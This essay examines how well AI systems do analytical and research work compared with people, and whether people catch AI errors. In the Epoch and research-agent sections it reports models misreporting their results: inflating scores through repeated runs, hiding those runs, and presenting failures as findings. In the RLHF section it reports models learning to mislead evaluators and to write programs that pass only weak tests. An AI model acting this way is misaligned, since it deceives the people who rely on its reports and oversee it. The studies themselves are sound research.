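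The method works only if someone has already defined the steps and the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. It would suit the thousands of small sums in the bicycle firm's accounts. It would be much less useful for predicting whether rivals will cut their prices, because mistaken assumptions about the market in the model could produce the same wrong answer on every call.

### Solving detective cases

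Puzzles like these leave out most of what makes analysis difficult in practice, such as deciding which facts matter. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) used a detective board game to compare people and AI on written evidence. Players read an introduction to a crime and answered a few questions about it. They then chose locations to visit, each of which revealed more text, and answered the same questions again after every visit. Models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, a common worry with tests of nested beliefs, because the game's publisher doesn't distribute the cases online.

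The human players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London. They earned an hourly wage, and the best player on each case earned double. They could take notes and reread everything they had found. The players and the models were tested on 37 questions from 11 cases, and GPT-4.1 marked each answer from 0 to 3. It gave the same mark as a human marker 87% of the time, while two human markers agreed with each other 89% of the time.

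The overall score is the average of the mark at the end of the case and the average mark across all its stages. This rewards players who work out the answer early.

| Player | Average over all stages | Final answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |

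GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, was about as good as the average student, while GPT-5 and o3-pro beat all five students. The best student came close to GPT-5 on the final answers, so most of GPT-5's lead over that student came from good guesses when little evidence was available. A firm that decides only after reading the whole file would care more about the final answers.

Five students are a very small sample. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 did better than 98% of such people would, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 100%. For GPT-4.1, the estimate is 53%, with an interval of 0% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether it did better or worse than most such people would.

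The students may also have been able to do better. The median time per case was 59 minutes, and slower players scored higher. Those who took 75 minutes scored about 0.60 more than those who took 50, nearly the whole gap between the average student and GPT-5. Perhaps the better players enjoyed the game more and spent longer on it, but Leelawat and Griffin suspect that the bonus discouraged players who saw little chance of winning it. A firm's analysts, with their jobs at stake, might try harder.

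The models did worse relative to the students as the cases got longer. The cases ranged from about 1,900 to 4,000 words, far less than these models can process at once. The trend was statistically significant at the usual 95% level for GPT-4.1 but only at 90% for GPT-5, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, a test on short documents would overstate how well a model compares with people on a file of several hundred pages.

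### Choosing what to look at

An analyst has to decide what to investigate as well as what to conclude. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that measures these skills separately. A player sees four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button favours red. In each round the game may block up to three buttons, so the player can't always press the one they want.

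At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the right one. If the first press of button A shows red, A's chance rises to 37.5%. If it shows green, A's chance falls to about 6%, because the right button rarely shows green. The best strategy is always to press the available button that seems most likely to be right. A player who does this and draws the conclusion the evidence best supports will win only 67.8% of games on average, because the evidence is sometimes misleading.

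The researchers recruited 50 people for a live competition, and 46 of them completed 100 games each. They won about 61% of the time. The best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

People and models differed in their skills despite the similar overall score. For each player, the researchers calculated the share of games a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence that the player had collected. They attributed any gap between the player's own win rate and this share to poor conclusions, and any gap between this share and 67.8% to pressing the wrong buttons. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions as well as people or better. But every model lost more than people did by choosing buttons badly, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

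Letting the models reason for longer reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the losses from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

The conditions were not equal. The competition lasted an hour, so people had about 36 seconds per game, or roughly four seconds per choice. One of the models wrote thousands of words of reasoning for a single choice. With more time and a pencil, people might have drawn conclusions as well as the models did.

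The result suggests that the bicycle firm could have an analyst decide which countries and rivals to research, and use an AI to weigh the findings. But the result comes from a single artificial game, and the models' weakness may be easy to fix. In the bargaining experiment, a short lesson got people to reason backwards. Telling a model to press the most likely button might similarly correct its weakness.

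### Forecasting the same events

Forecasting contests are closer to the firm's real problem because nobody knows the answers when the contest is held. A model can't have memorised them, and both people and AI can search for whatever information exists.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Winning one contest is limited evidence of skill, because the winner among many entrants is usually lucky as well as skilled.

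In a separate Metaculus comparison with a stronger human baseline, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) tested ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability, such as 61% instead of 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.13% instead of 50%. The bots therefore went from clearly worse than professionals to about equal in roughly a year.

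A firm that relies on one bot should expect worse results than the team of bots that tied with the professionals, because combining ten forecasts cancels out some of the individual errors, as it does for insurance underwriters. Tetlock found that experts' forecasts were close to chance for events about five years away. The questions in this test covered only a few months, so they can't show whether AI does any better over the length of a ten-year lease.

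### How long a score stays useful

Three quantities matter for delegation: how often people are wrong, how often the AI is wrong, and how many of the AI's errors a person would catch. Shared tests can measure the first two, but they don't measure the third. In the detective cases, GPT-5's wrong answers might have been obvious to a careful reader, or more convincing than the students' correct ones.

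The scores for AI also go out of date quickly. In the detective cases, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to about the top 5% during nine months of 2025. About half of this improvement came from the introduction of reasoning models and the rest from steady progress. Leelawat and Griffin considered about 2.45 the highest overall score that was clearly achievable, and they expected models to reach it by the end of 2026. After that, the test would no longer show which leading model was best.

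Old results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do than of what it can't. GPT-5 could already carry out 2,100 steps of simple addition in 2025, and later models will probably do at least as well. But the finding that models chose buttons badly may not hold for the next release.

Human scores should change more slowly than AI scores, so a firm can measure its staff once and retest only the AI. It could set aside 50 finished cases with known outcomes, have analysts work through them under normal conditions, and give the same files to each new model. The cases need to stay private so that the answers don't end up in any model's training data.

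## Tests of AI on work that takes professionals hours or days

We can't judge from hour-long puzzles and games how AI would do on a report that takes an analyst a week. METR, the organisation that devised the time horizon, tests agents on longer work, and forecasters rely heavily on its results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers these results the best available basis for extrapolating to very capable AI.

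### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software, that a program can mark automatically. They range in length from a few seconds to days. One of the longer tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, making a Python program faster by using a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours.

Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often they succeed. Finally, it fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the length of a task and *T* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

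1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)ᵇ)

The number *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the *T* and *b* that best fit the model's successes and failures. GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80% success imply a *b* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Unlike the constant-failure model, the curve summarises results without explaining why agents fail.

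An agent with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, but it will still fail some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

### From 30 seconds to 27 hours

In 2022 GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The early gains were probably easier than the later ones, given Nguyen and Fithian's findings on tasks shorter than 30 minutes.

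In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. But in METR's earlier data, those people succeeded on only about half of 90-minute tasks, so a model could beat them and still fail often.

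This growth has been hard to predict, even for specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure was close to the January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

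Most firms would want a success rate above 50%. The 80% horizons of earlier models were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 4.5 to 7 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially, from a lower level.

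The horizon also leaves out the agent's cost. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. In the delegation rule, the AI cost only $20 for a report on import rules, but its cost can be substantial on long projects.

### Weak points in the measure

Many of the human times are estimates. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Most of the human times for the November tasks are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks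 to upper bound AI*.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much these errors matter. If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as skilled people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. METR also ignores the time of people who failed. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished.

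The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon shrinks by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be biased, though, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would look shorter than they really are, and recent progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this and asked METR for it.

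METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it includes. When it added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so about a fifth of the apparent speed of progress depended on the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

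Another objection is that the people METR timed had relevant skills but did not know the code they were working on. METR's research suggests that this makes a large difference. On problems from its internal software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the code would finish it in between one and a half and five and a half hours. METR replies that a horizon describes work for a skilled newcomer, such as a contractor or a new employee. That is a fair comparison for an agent, which usually doesn't know the code either. But a firm deciding whether to delegate has to compare the agent with the employee who would otherwise do the work, and who may have years of experience with the same code or spreadsheet.

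The tasks are also mostly software, so the chart can't directly show how well AI does market research. In 2025, METR estimated horizons from tests in other fields. Horizons for mathematics contests and science questions were about as long as those for software and were growing at least as fast. On tasks where an agent operated a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Most of these tests had clear answers, so they don't measure how well AI does work that is hard to mark.

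METR's staff accept much of this criticism. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals get this wide when a model completes nearly all the tasks, because too few remain to measure its limit. METR added harder tasks in November partly for this reason. The evidence that horizons are growing rapidly is strong, but a firm should treat any single estimate as rough.

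### Office work, freelance projects and the standard of success

The research institute Epoch AI tested models on work that its employees do regularly, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research projects. It marked the results against the standards it applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

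The missing 35% often included what mattered most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The bicycle firm might similarly send out a survey with a broken link and get a report that nobody abroad wants an electric bicycle. An employee who trusted the report because most of it was competent would be badly misled.

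Epoch also removed one task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% average therefore leaves out work that AI already does well. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, on the remaining tasks, and none met the required standard.

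The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, is a wider test. It covers 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and product design. Reviewers compare an agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. A reader of Hong and colleagues noted a resemblance to Epoch's results. About 46% of the failures on the Index were complete but below professional quality, and about 36% were incomplete or unusable files. These agents are more than a year old, so their scores are not a guide to what current agents can do.

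OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, produced much higher scores. It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, and its tasks come from experienced professionals. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

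The results differ partly because the tests use different tasks and grading standards. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and most can be done in a single document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many of the freelance projects require several kinds of files that have to work together, such as drawings and a three-dimensional model of the same building. GDPval compares the AI's work with one professional's, which may itself have mistakes, so an AI report could tie with a human one even if a manager would send both back. Epoch grades work against an absolute standard, so a model can fail by missing one requirement.

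GDPval's comparison is closer to what a firm needs to choose between an agent and an employee. Epoch's standard is more useful for deciding whether anyone has to review the result before the firm uses it. An agent could score 83% on GDPval's comparison and still score zero by Epoch's standard.

### Inventing a training method

None of these office tasks requires a new discovery. Epoch AI separately tested whether models could make one by asking them to develop a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper about this method and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to run experiments.

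By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that the human method made. But it slowed training down, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' reports made their results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If a method with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to work in any one run, it has a 64% chance of appearing to work at least once in 20 runs. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

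The models struggled to carry out a known idea, not only to think of a new one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging where the idea came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it too failed to match the published result.

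Epoch tested the models on a single discovery, and chose one that had worked. People try many training methods that fail, so an average researcher with the same computing time might also have found nothing. The test shows that these models could not match a successful human project on demand, which is a higher standard than matching a typical researcher.

### Answering an unpublished research question

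The models in Epoch's test had a score to improve, but researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on this kind of work, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. It had to answer each question in a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

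The researchers chose these reviewers because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI papers and report only the ones that were accepted. A paper is less likely to impress people by luck if they have spent months on the question it addresses.

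The agents set up and ran the experiments and wrote both papers without human help. But the authors rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the lack of a clear result as a discovery, although the tests were too limited to support that conclusion.

The agents also managed the projects badly. Both had six days but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their budget for model use and exceeded the page limits. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the reviews identified problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

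Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to favor, were not satisfied either. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same problems, which makes it less likely that the software caused them. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and newer models have come out since.

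### Why checkable work gives a better picture

The tests use such different standards that their scores can't go on one scale.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's checkable tasks | The work passes automatic marking | Half of tasks that take a person 27 hours (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Professionals consider it at least as good as an expert's work | 83% of comparisons (March 2026) |
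| Epoch AI's office tasks | The work meets every requirement for an employee | None of six models (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The authors of the original study would accept it | Neither of two papers (2026) |

Part of the difference is real and comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and software adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can grade millions of attempts at once. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Decisions about entering a new market are also hard to train on, because nobody can try a million of them and reward the ones that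 made money.

Automatic checks also help while an agent is working. If a program fails its tests, the agent can revise the code until it passes. Claude's agents used Lean in this way for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent designing an experiment gets no such signal when it picks too small a sample, so it can finish the project and write a confident report without encountering anything that looks like an error.

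The rest of the difference comes from how the tests are designed. Designers have to specify in advance what a correct result looks like so that a program can mark it, and they usually supply everything needed to produce it. This removes work that a professional would have to do, such as finding out what the client wants. A high score is therefore good evidence that an AI can produce a specified result from supplied materials, but weak evidence that it can do the rest of the job.

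Whether a task can be checked only partly explains how well agents do it. In Udinmwen's figures, OpenAI's agents did badly on complex coding tasks, although programmers can test such code. Epoch's training method also had a score that the models could measure themselves. Models can use a score to see that an approach isn't working, but they still have to find a better one. A firm may therefore expect too much from an agent if it considers only whether it can check the task, and not whether the task requires an unfamiliar approach.

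### Whether the gap is closing

AI is improving at work that is hard to check. A year before METR's November report, every model's attempt at designing a useful evaluation was "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline above the bar", although METR did not consider any of the designs good enough to use. Models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At Epoch, one researcher tried to automate his own work in February, and AI failed every task. By October the best models met 65% of the requirements on a larger set of tasks, and they did one kind of task well enough for it to be handed over. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

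Epoch AI's findings on the recent acceleration suggest that AI is improving faster on checkable work, so the gap may still be growing. Faisal reports Naam's figures for the 80% horizon inside companies: about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give about six hours for Google's model. Naam estimates that this kind of gap has roughly tripled since June 2026.

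That estimate reflects changes in both the agents and the tasks they are given. As agents improve, staff replace the easy tasks with harder ones, which holds down the success rate inside a company. Some of the tasks may also be impossible or poorly explained. On a fixed set of hard-to-check tasks, the gap might have grown more slowly or not at all.

Nobody has measured AI on a set of judgement tasks for long enough to know how fast it is improving at them. METR has only a few such tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz calls this kind of work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". An expert has to spend hours or days on each result, and experts disagree. The rate of improvement in judgement therefore remains mostly a guess, even though the doubling time for checkable tasks can be fairly precise. The bicycle firm could plan for agents that do much longer calculations next year, but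 it has no similar basis for predicting when they will be able to choose which market to enter.

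## Experiments on whether people catch errors in AI work

Epoch AI's staff noticed when GPT-6 Astra presented the results of its own faulty settings as a discovery, because they knew how to run such an experiment themselves. A manager without that knowledge might have believed the report. Some critics of delegation conclude from cases like this that people can't safely outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves. They argue that a client who doesn't understand a problem can't tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one, or a good expert from a bad one.

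The usual reply, which is right about some tasks and wrong about others, is that people routinely outsource such thinking because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, the head of a phone company can tell whether a phone makes calls without being able to design every part of it.

### When checking is easier than doing

Suppose an AI finds that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Someone looking for those factors by hand might have to try more than 20 prime numbers, but checking them takes one multiplication. The checker needs to know how to multiply, not how to factor. Computer-checked proof extends this advantage to much longer reasoning.

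Computer programs are only partly like this. If an agent writes a program to track the bicycle firm's stock, a manager who can't code can enter ten deliveries and check the total. The manager will find it much harder to tell whether the program loses an order when two employees save at the same moment, or whether a stranger could read the customers' addresses. An experienced programmer would know to look for both problems.

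A strategy memo that recommends entering a new market contains even less that a manager can test. The manager can look up the tax rates and recalculate the revenue, but judging whether the memo focuses on the right rivals takes much of the knowledge needed to write it. The outcome won't be known for years and may depend a lot on luck.

Clients who can't judge an expert's work usually depend on other people who can. Patients easily mistake useless treatments for effective ones, but other doctors have some idea of what works. The bicycle firm could pay a consultant to review the memo, or test the AI on past decisions whose results the firm already knows. A review by a second AI helps only if somebody has a reason to trust that AI.

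### People, AI and the two together

If people can check only what they could do themselves, we would expect them to add little to the work of an AI that is better at the task than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that bear on this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

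The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted all 370 comparisons to standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people working without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Judging only by what the experiments measured, finding out which was stronger and letting it work alone would have given better results on average.

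The combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46, when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study that used the same design for both. The last column below gives the calculated accuracy of a person who always chose the correct answer when either they or the AI had it, assuming their errors were independent.

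| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | With perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People achieved most of the possible gain on the bird task, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every AI answer, because their changes introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

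This supports a weaker version of the argument against outsourcing. People who were worse than the AI were poor at correcting it, but they still did much better with its help than without it (by 0.74). Comparing the pair with whichever of the two did better alone also slightly understates the benefit of working together, since the better one in a given experiment may have been partly lucky.

The kind of task mattered as well. When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and AI did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better, though that figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

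Most of those experiments used AI systems for classification or prediction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error of this figure and the earlier 0.23 overlap, so people haven't necessarily become worse at working with AI. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

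AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 review. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An AI from a different model family mostly agreed with the first one, but both AIs could still have misread the same papers. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and since peer review takes months, few of them can have used the models of late 2026.

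If the pattern holds, giving a person the final say will lower average accuracy on more and more tasks as AI improves. A firm might still want a person to decide, because all errors have equal weight in average accuracy, whether the error is a misspelt name or a ruinous contract.

### How often people accept wrong answers

These averages don't measure the catch rate, because they combine the errors people catch with the correct answers people reject. To measure it, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

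In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into categories by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

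One possible remedy is to show people how confident the AI is. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores led people to trust an AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than giving numbers. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with a language model's answers. When the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Neither approach can help much when a model is confident but wrong.

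Explanations don't always help people catch an AI's errors. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, an AI suggested an exit to a maze and its explanation showed the route. On hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a marked path is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations seem to help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. A paragraph on why a rival won't cut its prices doesn't give the reader a quick way to check that claim.

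Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations or confidence displays across the experiments up to 2023. In their 2026 review, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. This may be because a language model can explain the particular point at issue, while many earlier systems only highlighted the words or pixels that had influenced their answers.

Making people think first can also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that over-reliance fell when people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or had to wait for it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so if a firm lets its staff choose their software, they may pick a design that leads them to catch fewer errors.

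People check AI work less when they are in a hurry. In a 2024 study using logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure also changed which kinds of AI assistance were useful. They noticed that only some people were consistently prone to over-relying on the AI, so the share of errors a firm catches may depend on which employee does the checking.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

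How often people catch errors also depends on how developers trained the AI. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, this training can reward answers that contain it.

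Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They hired 35 people who were used to close reading, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each evaluator saw a question about a passage of around 3,800 words, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the correct answer and earned twice as much if they were right. Reading the full passage would take about 15 minutes.

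The training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but it made the wrong answers more persuasive. The share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. Their overall error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. In a second version of the training, based on ratings from a public website, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 53% to 30%.

A fall in the catch rate from 59% to 35% could reverse a decision to delegate. In the example from Huang and colleagues, delegating is worthwhile only if the worker catches at least about 38% of the AI's errors.

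The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and arguments with subtle causal errors. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. A correct program had to pass all the tests, 34 on average. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. The share of wrong programs that people approved rose by 18 percentage points. The manager who tests the stock program with ten deliveries could miss errors in the same way.

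Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers automatically, using a method that examines a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

This experiment is weak evidence about current AI. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and on the programming task the researchers rewarded little except passing easy tests. Critics who reviewed the code in 2025 argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and prone to this kind of failure. When they repeated one experiment without the bugs, they did not find the effect. Still, staff who check a new model's work as carefully as before may catch fewer errors, which is a good reason to measure the catch rate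 again after switching models.

### AI critics and debate

AI might help people find errors they would miss alone. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to find bugs in computer code. It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

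A reviewer can catch every error by objecting to everything, so false alarms matter too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures both detection and false alarms, using research proposals that experts had judged sound or unsound. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, flagged only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and approved all the sound ones. With harsher instructions, it flagged 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones.

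Suppose a firm has 100 proposals and 20 of them are unsound. The harsher reviewer would flag about 11 unsound proposals and 20 sound ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be wrong. Someone would have to work out which objections were right, and a person who couldn't judge the proposals may not be able to judge the objections either.

Structured debate is meant to make that judgement easier. Two debaters argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with human debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared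 with 60% for people who answered without help.

The debaters in both studies could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine, which gave the judges something easy to check. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from simply showing people one written argument for each answer. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and results on other tasks were mixed.

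A debate between two AIs about import rules could work well, because both can quote the regulations. If they debate what rivals will charge in five years, they have no such text to quote, though they may still point out assumptions the firm overlooked.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing a research project is more like the strategy memo than the story questions, since nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make such choices in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. In the test, a model reads two research proposals and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred.

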